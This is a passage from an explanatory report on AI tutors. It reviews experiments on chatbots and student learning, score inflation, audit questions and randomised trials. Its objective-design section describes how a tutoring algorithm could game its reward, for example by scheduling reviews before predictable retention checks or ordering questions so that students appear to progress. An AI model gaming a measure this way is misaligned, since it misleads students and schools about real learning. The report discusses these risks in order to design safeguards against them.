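- The GPT Tutor group had the same chatbot with extra instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and the instructions told the model to give hints without revealing the full solution.

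An earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates behind these average marks:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the control group, which used a textbook, GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam marks. A school that compared only practice marks would have ranked GPT Base above the textbook, even though the students who used GPT Base had learned less.

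The evidence suggests that GPT Base left students unprepared for the exam mainly because they copied its answers, not because its mistakes misled them. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the most common message from students. But its errors of logic lowered students' marks on the practice problem concerned, with no clear effect on the matching exam problem. Errors of arithmetic, which students should have been able to spot, lowered practice marks about as much as errors of logic did. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but if copying was the main cause, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice marks further and still leave students unprepared for the exam.

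GPT Tutor's instructions led students to send more messages, spend 13% more time with the chatbot and, over the four sessions, increasingly try an answer themselves or ask for help with a step. The instructions gave the chatbot correct solutions and told it to withhold them from students, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show why this effort produced no gain in the exam.

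Students misjudged the effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

The experiment shows that students depended on the help. Because the exam came at the end of the same session, it couldn't measure what they retained over days or weeks.

### Experiments that measured a delay

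*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) measured retention and found a benefit. In the study, 211 students at an American college had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. On a test without help straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 SD) than the others, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could account for up to a third of the gain on that test.

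The benefit seems to have depended on how students used the chatbot. About half of the users mainly asked it for explanations, and about a third had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote essays 0.54 SD better than the control group's while they had access, but only 0.02 SD better a week later without it. Students who asked for explanations were still 0.29 SD ahead on the later knowledge test. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain part of this.

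The task may explain why the results differ from those in Turkey. A chatbot's explanation of gene editing contains the facts students will be tested on, whereas a finished algebra solution doesn't give them practice in solving equations. Students also had little reason to save time in the 35-minute session. Contractor and Reyes point out that in ordinary coursework many students use AI to finish sooner, and may learn less as a result.

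Strömberg, Lei and Wu found that pattern in a study that followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, but scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. Students chose whether to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. But the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast with high marks, as one would expect if they had handed the work to a chatbot.

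NUMI combined an AI tutor with the rule about three right answers, so a student who relied on the AI for one question still had to solve the next. Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions than students under the same rule without AI, but they needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. A week later, they scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe this gain as only marginally significant, though it is about as large as the benefit of the practice itself.

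*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that across 20 strong causal studies, AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Tools that guided students' reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots.

### How students game a tutor

A student games a tutor when she looks for the quickest way to get an answer accepted instead of solving the problem. If hints come in stages and the last one contains the answer, she can click through them in a few seconds and type it in. NUMI makes this harder. Its help button offers a choice between two possible first steps, one based on a common misconception, and then disappears until she has attempted two more questions.

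A student can guess quickly until the software lets her move on. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random needs 84 questions on average to get three right in a row, which takes about seven minutes at five seconds each. If she can rule out two options on each question, she needs only 14 questions, or just over a minute. Careless guessing can also make the mastery estimate too low, and the tutor will then assign practice on skills she already has.

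Copying answers from a chatbot distorts the tutor's estimate the most. The answers will be right whether or not the student knows the skill, so they are no evidence that she does. In the BKT example, three copied answers raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.98, while her real chance of knowing the skill stays at 0.40 if she learns nothing from copying. The tutor then ends her practice and moves on to topics that depend on the skill.

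Logs can reveal all three habits. A student who asks for the next hint after one second hasn't read the last one, and one who answers a long word problem in four seconds probably hasn't read the question. A written answer that appears all at once probably came from somewhere else, so Contractor and Reyes had their software save students' writing at intervals to check for blocks of text that appeared suddenly. A single fast answer is weak evidence, because a student who knows the material also answers quickly.

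Comparing types of question over time gives stronger evidence. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million ALEKS records from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It didn't detectably change among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use a chatbot.

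The researchers then looked at ALEKS's college placement test, which some students take under supervision and others at home. The time supervised students spent on word problems didn't fall relative to graph problems, so students hadn't simply become faster at word problems.

Relative to graph problems, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. For a student who would once have had a 60% chance of answering correctly, the chance would now be about 53% with a supervisor and 74% at home. The size of the supervised decline is uncertain, and the odds could have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues also couldn't observe who used AI, and the practice records and placement results came from different groups of students. But few things other than AI use would make students look worse under supervision and better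 at home.

### Checks a designer can run

ALEKS chooses one in 30 of its placement test questions at random, regardless of its estimate of what the student knows. A tutor can do the same during practice and check its predictions against the student's answers.

With the guess and slip rates in the BKT example, students with an estimated 95% chance of knowing a skill should answer about 87% of new questions on it correctly. If they score 60% on the same day with all help switched off, the estimate was too high, perhaps because it counted answers that came from hints or a chatbot. This check needs supervision, for example during ten minutes of class. Otherwise, as the ALEKS results suggest, students who rely most on a chatbot may look as if they have learned the most.

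If the students score 87% that day but 55% a month later without further practice, they have forgotten some of what they learned. The designer should choose the skills for this delayed check at random, because students remember some kinds of material better than others. A third set of questions can test the same skill in a different format, such as decimal sums set out side by side instead of vertically.

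Five questions from each of 100 students are enough to show a large gap for the group, though not to judge any one student. To help the designer look for the cause, the software should store how long the student took on each answer, which hints she had opened and whether it was her first attempt. The mastery estimate should give credit only for right answers on a first attempt without help. If the tutor includes a chatbot, the designer can also record how much help it gave, for instance on the five-level scale that Lee and colleagues used for chatbot replies, which runs from no real help to a complete solution.

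The Chinese study recommends tracking how long students spend on homework instead of their marks, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Time is a useful warning sign but a poor target, because if a tutor rewards students for spending longer on each problem, some will leave the app open while they do something else. When a student's answers are unusually fast and nearly all correct, a teacher can ask her to solve a similar problem in class to see whether she has mastered the skill or copied the answers.

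## Adding coverage, retention and audit questions to the objective

If checks show that students forget what they practised, or never cover part of the syllabus, the builder can change what the tutor maximises. The simplest objective is the expected exam score, given the hours available. A builder who changes one part of this objective at a time can calculate how much each change lowers the expected score.

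### A minimum of time for every topic

One change is to give every topic on the syllabus a minimum amount of time, whether or not the exam tests it. The tutor then allocates the remaining hours according to expected points, as before.

Suppose the student who has 20 hours and starts with fractions also has statistics on her syllabus, but her exam never tests it. Without a minimum time for statistics, her best plan adds 27.2 points. If the tutor reserves 2 hours for statistics, the best plan for the other 18 adds 25.3. The 2 hours come out of algebra and geometry, where each hour would have added nearly a point.

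| Hours reserved for statistics | Points gained with 20 hours in all | Points gained with 40 hours in all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 35.2 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 23.1 | 34.5 |
| 6 | 20.6 | 34.0 |

Each further hour reserved lowers her expected score by more than the one before, because the tutor gives up the least productive exam practice first. The loss is smaller if she starts earlier. With 40 hours, reserving 2 lowers her expected score by only about 0.3 points, since she would already have gained most of what the exam topics can offer.

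If the syllabus had ten untested topics, even a minimum of 2 hours for each would use up all 20 hours. The builder could give four of them half an hour each in the same total time as 2 hours of statistics, but half an hour may be too short to teach anything.

Requiring a minimum amount of time also doesn't guarantee learning, because a student can leave a video running. The builder could require a minimum mastery estimate instead, but then nobody knows in advance how long it will take, and a student who lacks a prerequisite might need 10 hours. A reasonable compromise is to cap the time and end with a few questions, so that the school can see whether the student learned anything.

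### Who decides, and what the student should know

Whether 2 hours of statistics are worth nearly 2 exam points depends on who loses the points and who benefits from the statistics. An adult preparing for a visa test should decide for herself, since both the loss and the benefit are mainly hers. For a school pupil, the people who wrote the syllabus have already decided that statistics matters, so the school should normally keep the minimum. If the exam leads to a nursing licence, patients may suffer when a candidate skips an untested topic, so the licensing body has a good claim to set the minimum.

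The company that sells the tutor has the weakest claim. It advertises score gains, and every reserved hour makes them smaller.

The decision is hardest in a competitive exam, where a candidate who scores 2 points lower may lose her place to someone whose tutor has no minimum. The examiners can do more about this than she can, because if they tested statistics even occasionally, studying it would no longer put her at a disadvantage.

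Whoever decides, the tutor should tell the student how covering untested material is likely to affect her score. It could tell her that the plan includes 2 hours of statistics, which her exam doesn't test, and that she would probably gain about 2 more points without it. It should also explain why the plan includes statistics. The prediction for either plan could be wrong by much more than 2 points, but many of the errors affect both plans equally, so the predicted difference is more reliable than either prediction. If she may opt out, the tutor can offer to move the statistics to the week after the exam. If she may not, the tutor should still tell her about the lost points, because she might want to find another 2 hours to study for the exam.

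### Credit for later knowledge

To reward retention, the builder can make the objective *S* + *bL*, where *S* is the expected exam score, *L* is the knowledge, in points, that the student will still have next term, and *b* is how much a later point matters compared with an exam point. In the earlier example, spacing an hour of study instead of cramming lowered the exam score by 1 point but left the student with 3 more points of later knowledge, so the tutor will space the hour if *b* is more than one-third.

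The tutor can learn how to raise *L* only from answers that students give weeks after practising. An eight-week course could include questions in week six about topics from week two. But if the tutor can predict when those questions will appear, it can increase its reward by scheduling a quick review the day before. The builder should therefore choose the dates at random and keep them out of the data that the tutor uses for planning.

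Retention credit covers what a student remembers, but not how much faster she will learn something new. To include that, the objective has to cover a longer period. The student with only 8 hours before her exam scores 0.7 points more if she skips fractions. Suppose she then spends 10 hours on algebra next term, under the same assumptions about how fast she learns. She will gain about 13.8 points if she has learned fractions and 7.6 if she hasn't. A tutor that counts both terms will teach fractions unless a point now is worth about nine times as much as a point next term.

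The further ahead the tutor plans, the less reliable its predictions become. It should ask the student whether she will go on studying mathematics, since it can't tell that from her past answers.

### Uncertain gains and varied formats

Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average stops a tutor from systematically choosing topics that look good by luck. A builder can also subtract a penalty for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the corrected return is 1.4 points an hour for probability, with a typical error of 0.5, and 1.2 for percentages, with a typical error of 0.1. If the tutor subtracts the whole typical error from each, probability falls to 0.9 and percentages to 1.1, so it assigns percentages.

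On average this reduces the student's gain by 0.2 points an hour, but it makes her result more predictable. That trade-off suits a student just above the pass mark but not one far below it, whose only chance of passing may be an unlikely large gain. The discount also directs practice away from topics on which the tutor has little data, which makes the occasional question on neglected topics more important.

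Varied question formats guard against a different error, mistaking skill at one kind of question for knowledge of the topic. Koretz (2015) reports in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that, over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test included 12 questions on a standard about applying percentages. In 11 of them, students had to calculate the result from the original amount and the percentage. A tutor that learned from those tests would have no reason to ask for the original price of a coat that costs $60 after a 25% discount.

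The format of a test question can remove much of its difficulty. According to Koretz, Massachusetts gave tenth-graders the formula for the volume of a box and generally asked about boxes that were completely full. Singapore's exam at the end of sixth grade gave no formula and asked pupils to compare partly filled containers of different sizes.

The builder can score a student on each topic by averaging her results over several question formats. If she answers 90% of questions correctly in the exam's format and 50% in each of two others, her average is 63%, and the topic stays in her study plan. Practising the other formats will add few points to her exam score if the exam never uses them, but it protects her if the examiners change the format.

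### The Exam Readiness Index

Verma's Exam Readiness Index (2025), which also supplied the rule about recommending skills one step ahead, combines several such measures into a score from 0 to 100. It has six components:

- Mastery measures success on practice questions, adjusted for difficulty.
- Coverage measures how much of the syllabus the student has shown evidence on.
- Retention falls with the time since she last recalled a topic successfully.
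- Pace compares her speed with the exam's time limits.
- Volatility measures how steady her scores are.
- Endurance measures how well she keeps up her performance late in a session.

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the index is their weighted average. Within mastery, coverage and retention, each topic counts according to its weight in the syllabus. This protects an untested topic, such as statistics, only if the weights come from the full syllabus. If the builder takes them from past exam papers, statistics gets a weight of zero in all three components.

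In an average, a high score on one component can also offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a student who scores 0.9 on five components and 0.2 on retention has an index of 78, the same as someone who scores 0.78 on everything. A tutor that maximised the index could improve her pace and leave her retention at 0.2. A builder who cares about retention should set a minimum for it, as with time on a topic.

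Verma proves that there is a single best set of weights once the designer has expressed certain preferences as a convex optimisation problem, but the proof doesn't show which preferences are right. The paper also gives a formula for the margin of error. With ten equally weighted topics and 20 answers on each, the 95% margin for mastery is about 10 points out of 100, and halving it would take 80 answers on each topic. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which they aren't when a tutor chooses each question based on the last. Verma leaves testing the index on students to future work, so it is better to treat the index as a list of things to measure than as a validated score.

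### Rewarding progress

Another approach rewards the tutor for how quickly a student improves instead of for the exam score. Clement and colleagues (2015) used a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It mostly picks the option with the highest recent rewards but sometimes tries the others. In their tutor, the options were types of exercise and the reward was the student's recent progress.

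In one version, the algorithm compares a student's latest answers on an exercise type with the answers just before them. If she got one of four right and then three of four, her progress is 0.5. If she got all eight right, or all eight wrong, her progress is zero. The tutor therefore moves on from exercises she has mastered and from those still too hard for her, without needing a model of the exam. Clement and colleagues tried it with seven- and eight-year-olds who were learning about numbers by handling money. In a later trial with children of that age, members of the team reported that the children learned more with the algorithm than with a fixed sequence designed by hand.

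Rewarding progress is better than rewarding the share of right answers, because a tutor can't earn the reward by repeating old material. But this reward counts all progress equally, so the tutor may favour a trivial skill that students pick up fast. The tutor can also make students appear to progress by asking hard questions first and easy ones later, or by adding hints halfway through. To prevent these problems, the builder has to weight each skill by its importance to the subject, and hold difficulty and help constant when measuring progress.

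### Audit questions inside the live test

All these objectives depend on measures that the tutor can influence. School testing has the same problem, and a separate audit test such as the national assessment solves only part of it, because such tests cover few grades and students may not try hard on them. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed putting the audit inside the exam itself. Most questions stay as they are, but some, called audit items, avoid the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. Students answer both kinds on the same day and have the same reason to try on each.

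Audit items can test content that the exam usually omits, or test familiar content in an unfamiliar style. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem often use triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5, or 5, 12 and 13, and one test-preparation book advised students to memorise those ratios. An audit item could use a triangle whose third side isn't a whole number, so that students would need to know the theorem, not just the ratios, to answer it.

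Suppose that students answer 60% of ordinary questions and 55% of audit items correctly in the first year, and 75% and 58% three years later. The first-year gap shows that the audit items were slightly harder to begin with. Since then, ordinary results have risen by 15 points and audit results by 3, so most of the gain hasn't carried over to questions that students couldn't anticipate.

The first-year figures are essential. Without them, a school would see only a gap of 17 points and couldn't tell how much came from the difficulty of the audit items. Yet in the first year nobody knows which patterns teachers will exploit. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that handle this conflict differently:

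- The examiners can include one set of audit items from the start. This gives a clean baseline, but the items may miss the patterns that matter, and teachers may learn to recognise them.
- They can try out several sets in the first year and then use a different one each year, which makes the items harder to anticipate.
- They can add audit items after two or three years, aimed at patterns that have become obvious. This misses any inflation that has already happened, although it can still show which schools have larger gaps.
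- They can combine an early set with a later one, if the test has room for both.
- They can give both kinds of question to students elsewhere who don't take the exam, to find out how hard the items are without preparation. Those students may skip the harder-looking audit items, which would make inflation look smaller than it is.

Koretz gives several reasons why examiners don't make the whole exam unpredictable, which would seem simpler. Adapting old questions is cheaper than inventing new ones, surprises provoke protests from teachers and parents, and similar questions make it easier to compare one year with the next. But the similarity can also distort that comparison. Examiners usually repeat a few secret questions to put two years' tests on the same scale. If students have practised similar questions, they find the repeated ones easier, and the examiners record the difference as a rise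 in achievement.

### The first trials in New York

New York's mathematics tests were a good place to try audit items because researchers already knew the scores were inflated. During the first three years of the state's testing programme, average eighth-grade scores rose nearly seven times as much as New York's results on the national assessment over roughly the same period. The state education department supplied data and let the researchers try out new designs, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011).

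*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports three trials in fourth, seventh and eighth grade. In the first, the researchers put audit items into a field test that didn't count for students. In the second, they put audit items into the live test, but the state allowed at most four in each version. In the third, they used questions the state had added on standards it had never tested before.

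The researchers had no results from the testing programme's first year, so they couldn't measure score inflation directly and compared groups of pupils instead. Teachers give extra preparation to "bubble kids", the pupils just below the pass mark. If that preparation inflates scores, these pupils should lose more marks than others when they move from ordinary questions to audit items.

In fourth grade they did, in all seven comparisons that were reliable enough to use. The gap also tended to be larger for poorer students and schools, but less consistently. In seventh grade, the audit items in most versions were barely harder than the ordinary questions, which suggests they weren't working as an audit.

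Each student answered so few audit items that the gap between results on audit and ordinary items was a very noisy measure. Koretz and colleagues had also kept many audit items similar to the ordinary ones, so that a difference in results would reflect preparation and not some unrelated difficulty, but some were probably too similar to surprise students. In one grade, the state may also have made its ordinary items less predictable, which would have narrowed the gap. The fourth-grade results are encouraging evidence that audit items can show where score inflation is worse, but the trials couldn't measure how much there was overall.

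### Questions the tutor never trains on

A tutoring company can do the same by holding back some questions on every skill. The tutor never assigns them as practice, and the company never uses the answers to train its models or choose a student's next topic. The questions should vary in format, and students shouldn't see the solutions afterwards.

The company has an advantage over a state because new students arrive all the time. It can give them both ordinary and held-back questions before they start practising, to find out how hard the held-back ones are for students the tutor hasn't taught. Suppose a group of new students answers 52% of ordinary questions and 48% of held-back ones correctly. After 20 hours of practice, they answer 81% of new ordinary questions and 60% of unseen held-back ones correctly. They improved by 29 points on ordinary questions and 12 on held-back ones, so more than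 half of the gain on ordinary questions depends on the kind of question the tutor uses.

Audit questions take little of each student's time. Five held-back questions from each of 200 students give 1,000 answers, enough to estimate the group's percentage to within about 3 points either way if the answers are roughly independent. The main drawback is that the tutor can't use these answers, which would have improved its estimate of what each student knows.

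A company can also start optimising for held-back questions by accident. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of its tutor on these questions, and each result is typically off by 1.5 points. The best-looking version will appear about 2.3 points better than the average by chance. If the company picks that version and advertises its result, it has used the held-back questions to choose the tutor. To find out how good that version is, it needs a second set of questions that it hasn't used to make any choices.

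### Renewing the questions

Audit questions also become less useful as people get to know them. Students share them, and teachers and builders adjust to whatever the audit rewards. According to Koretz, E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised tests, warned in 1951 that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become the real aim of teaching. A retention check or a set of unusual formats could also become the aim once a company's reputation depends on it.

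The company can write several sets of audit questions, try them all on newcomers and use a different one each term. The sets have to differ in style as well as wording, or practice for one will carry over to the next. A language model can easily produce new questions, but if it works from past ones it is likely to copy the patterns an audit should avoid. Test-makers have built templates for producing near-identical questions, and Koretz cites a study in which people did better on these than on questions with the same mathematics in a different style. A teacher who writes audit questions should therefore start from the syllabus and look at past papers only to see what to avoid.

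Few organisations have much reason to add audit questions, because an audit can only leave reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in a school accountability system wants those gains to be large, and suggest that an independent body may have to run the audit. In 2020 Koretz wrote that proposals to redesign tests in this way "have not affected practice", a remark quoted in Nonpartisan Education's critical list of his statements.

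A tutoring company that published its results on held-back questions would look worse than rivals that published only score gains. A school can avoid this problem by commissioning the questions itself, keeping them from the company and tying part of the fee to how much students improve on them. The company will then have a reason to find out what the questions are, so the school will need new ones every year.

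## Judging a tutor by controlled trials

Held-back questions can show that students improved on material they couldn't anticipate, but not that the tutor caused the improvement, because the same students might have improved just as much with a textbook. To find out, researchers have to compare students who use the tutor with similar students who don't. Many advertised figures don't include this comparison.

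### Gains and effects

A gain is the difference between a student's scores before and after she uses a product. An effect is the difference between her score after using it and the score she would have got without it. Nobody can observe that hypothetical score, so researchers estimate it from other students' scores.

Coaching for the SAT shows how much a raw score gain can differ from the gain due to coaching. In a 1995 study commissioned by Kaplan, a test-preparation company, students who spent 36 hours in its course scored an average of 120 points higher on the SAT than on the PSAT, a preliminary version. But students who took no course also had more months of school and practice from taking the PSAT. Derek Briggs, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, compared coached and uncoached students in a national survey that followed 16,500 young people from eighth grade. *Study: Test-Preparation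 Courses Raise Scores Only Slightly* (Zehr, 2001) reports that, after he adjusted for differences such as family income, coaching added 14 to 15 points in mathematics and 6 to 8 in the verbal section, each on an 800-point scale.

Briggs summed up his message as "A gain is different from an effect." If Kaplan's course had the average effect Briggs estimated, its students would have gained about 100 of their 120 points without it.

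Kaplan's Seppy Basili objected that Briggs had averaged long courses together with sessions of less than a day. That is a fair complaint, but the longer kinds of coaching didn't come close to 120 points either. Even before the adjustments, students with private tutors gained only 19 points more in mathematics than students without them, and commercial classes had a similar effect. Basili also told Zehr that Kaplan could hardly find students who did no preparation. A company can instead compare its course with whatever preparation other students choose, which is the comparison a buyer needs anyway.

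Riiid reports the same kind of gain for Santa, its TOEIC app. SoftBank's *Riiid*, an interview with a product lead at the company, gives an average gain of 150 points from 30 minutes of study a day over less than three months. That is at most about 45 hours of study, so users gained at least 3 points an hour. Riiid's two other published figures imply about 6 and more than 16 points an hour. The three figures may describe different users. None has a comparison group, so some of the gain may be due to English classes or a job that requires English.

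Luck can produce a gain too. Suppose a woman who usually scores about 650 on an English exam has a bad day and scores 610. Disappointed, she downloads an app and takes the exam again. She will score about 650 on average even if the app teaches her nothing, and the company can count the extra 40 points as a gain. People who do unusually well the first time are less likely to sign up, so drops in their scores don't offset her gain. The average gain will be higher still if it covers only users who chose to report their new scores.

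### What a convincing trial needs

Random assignment solves most of these problems. If a coin toss decides who gets the tutor, motivated students, unlucky students and students with other lessons end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any later difference between the groups must be due to the tutor or to chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

Random assignment works only if the researchers count everyone they assigned, including students who stopped using the tutor. A trial that Squirrel AI's own staff ran in Chengdu in 2018 shows why (Cui, Xue and Thai, 2019, *Performance comparison of an AI-based Adaptive Learning System in China*). They randomly assigned 203 middle-school students to five hours of mathematics over three days, either with the software or with experienced teachers. Students who used the software gained 9.4 points out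 of 100, and those taught by teachers gained 1.8, a difference of 0.68 SD.

But those averages include only students who finished. The software group lost 11 of its 101 students and the teachers' group lost 29 of its 102. If the 29 would have gained 10 points each and the 11 nothing, the difference between the full groups would be about 4 points instead of 7.6. The 29 would have had to gain about 25 points each to erase the difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result, but nobody can tell how much of it dropout does explain.

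A trial should measure its outcome with a test the provider did not write, since a provider knows what its product teaches. Cui and colleagues did this well. A local teacher from outside the team wrote the tests from a list of topics and standards, and independent experts checked that the questions didn't favour the software.

Students should also take the test without the tutor's help, as they did in the Turkish school experiment.

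Finally, at least one test should come after a delay. The Chengdu students took their test ten minutes after the last lesson, so the effect may not have lasted the week. The lessons also reviewed topics from the previous term, which suits software that skips what a student already knows. The trial is therefore better evidence about quick revision than about learning something new.

A trial also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD from final scores alone, researchers need about 1,600 students in each group. If they also have earlier scores that closely predict the final ones (a correlation of 0.8), they need fewer than 600. A school that tries a tutor on 100 students and compares them with 100 others could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more without earlier scores, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence against the tutor.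 When researchers assign whole classes, the number of classes matters more than the number of students, because everyone in a class shares a teacher.

### Narrow tests and broad tests

The same learning can produce a large effect on one test and a tiny one on another. Suppose a course has 40 topics, and a tutor teaches 4 of them and raises students' results on those topics from 50% to 70%.

- A test of 20 questions on the 4 topics rises by 4 questions. If scores on it have a standard deviation of 5 questions, the effect is 0.8 SD.
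- An exam with one question on each of the 40 topics rises by 0.8 of a question. If its standard deviation is 8 questions, the effect is 0.1 SD.

Real evaluations show a gap of about this size. In 2016 James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher combined 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, the generation of software before chatbots. The average effect was 0.73 SD on tests written locally for the evaluation and 0.13 SD on standardised tests. The 2025 meta-analysis of test preparation found an effect of 0.26 SD on the test students had prepared for and 0.06 SD on other tests. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the usual range for experiments with mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

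Many of the most impressive results for newer AI tutors come from tests taken soon after the lesson. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard experiment in which students learned about twice as much from a physics lesson with an AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test straight afterwards. The British trial of LearnLM, Google's chatbot, measured how students did on the next topics. According to *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary, they succeeded 66% of the time after chatting with LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after pre-written hints. Neither experiment shows the effect on end-of-year exam scores.

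Students can learn what a tutor taught and still show only a small gain on a broad test, so a school can first work out how large a gain to expect. Suppose the tutor covers a tenth of an exam and raises scores on a narrow test of that material by 20 percentage points. The total exam score should then rise by 2 points. If it rises by only half a point, most of the gain on the narrow test depended on how that test asked its questions. If it rises by 4 points, students have probably applied what they learned to other topics.

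### Khanmigo in Tennessee

One of the largest and longest trials so far used a broad test. Oreopoulos and Low studied the lesson and exercise website of Khan Academy, an American nonprofit, together with its chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who are behind in mathematics attend daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.

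In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before, and in 14 of the 18 schools they were already using some practice software. The researchers measured the outcome with MAP, a national test the district gives all its students three times a year.

Students in the chosen grades scored about 0.06 SD higher per school year, and 0.08 SD higher in the second year, when they practised more. The true effect for both years could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.13 SD.

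Students leave the remedial sessions once their scores improve enough, and 40% of those in the study had left by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low kept counting them. If they had dropped everyone who left, they would have removed the students the program helped most, and compared its slowest learners with a wider mix of students from the other grades.

Keeping these students in the study lowers the average, because they no longer do the practice. In the second year, students were enrolled in the sessions for about 61% of their time in the study. Dividing the effect of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of taking part. Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, calls this "the number I want to anchor on". He founded Khan Academy and so has a reason to prefer the higher figure, but the estimate is legitimate because it scales up a difference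 between randomly chosen groups rather than comparing keen users with reluctant ones. It is too high if students kept benefiting after they left. A district should plan on 0.084 SD, since its students will leave the sessions too.

The chatbot probably added little. Students gained about 0.007 SD for each hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found about 0.005 SD an hour on average, and up to 0.009 in the classrooms that used the time best. This comparison is indirect, because the trial had no group that used the website without the chatbot. But the records of students' messages also suggest a small effect. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers,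 such as a number, or clicks on a suggested prompt.

Khan Academy uses students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may prepare them better for MAP than for other tests. The researchers registered Tennessee's state test as a second main outcome because Khan Academy doesn't use it to choose exercises, but the results weren't ready when they published in August 2026. If the effect is much smaller on the state test, part of the gain was specific to MAP.

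Even a small effect can be worth paying for. The licence costs about $15 per student per year, and the district already staffed the sessions. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

A trial at the University of Maryland had a much less encouraging result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant to the course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and drew on materials the instructor selected.

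When sections of the same course were compared, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all the courses the estimate was 0.29 SD lower, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure. Students with access also took part 0.90 SD less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

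In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) argues that these effects are too large to believe. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those opened it just once, so Bartanen would expect an effect close to zero.

The arithmetic supports his view. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their scores would have to have fallen by about 1.9 SD on average to lower the average for all students by 0.29 SD. A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, in many cases after a single session.

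The assistant could have affected the others indirectly, for instance if instructors changed how they taught once they had it. But the two groups of instructors may also have differed from the start. There were only fifteen instructors on each side, and a final grade depends on who gives it. The participation figure also depends on the instructor, who decides how many online activities to set. Scores on a common exam, graded by markers who didn't know which students had the assistant, would have been a much better measure.

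The trial also tested very little tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors were using it at the end of term. By default, the assistant answered directly. Liu and colleagues found that about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% involved practice or test preparation. The result is weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades, but it is a reason to run a better trial before giving such an assistant to a whole university.

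### Goblins and the five-percent problem

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also worked on a study with more favourable results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, gave 6,000 middle-school students access to Goblins, a website where an AI tutor helps with mathematics problems by text, voice and a shared whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems. Students who solved at least two a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised end-of-year test than similar students who solved fewer or none.

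Researchers did not randomly assign students to use Goblins. Students who solved more problems may have been more diligent, and diligent students tend to do better in mathematics whatever software they use. Their teachers may also have differed, because some set Goblins for the whole class and others ignored it. Researchers can match students on earlier scores but not on how hard they were going to work. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

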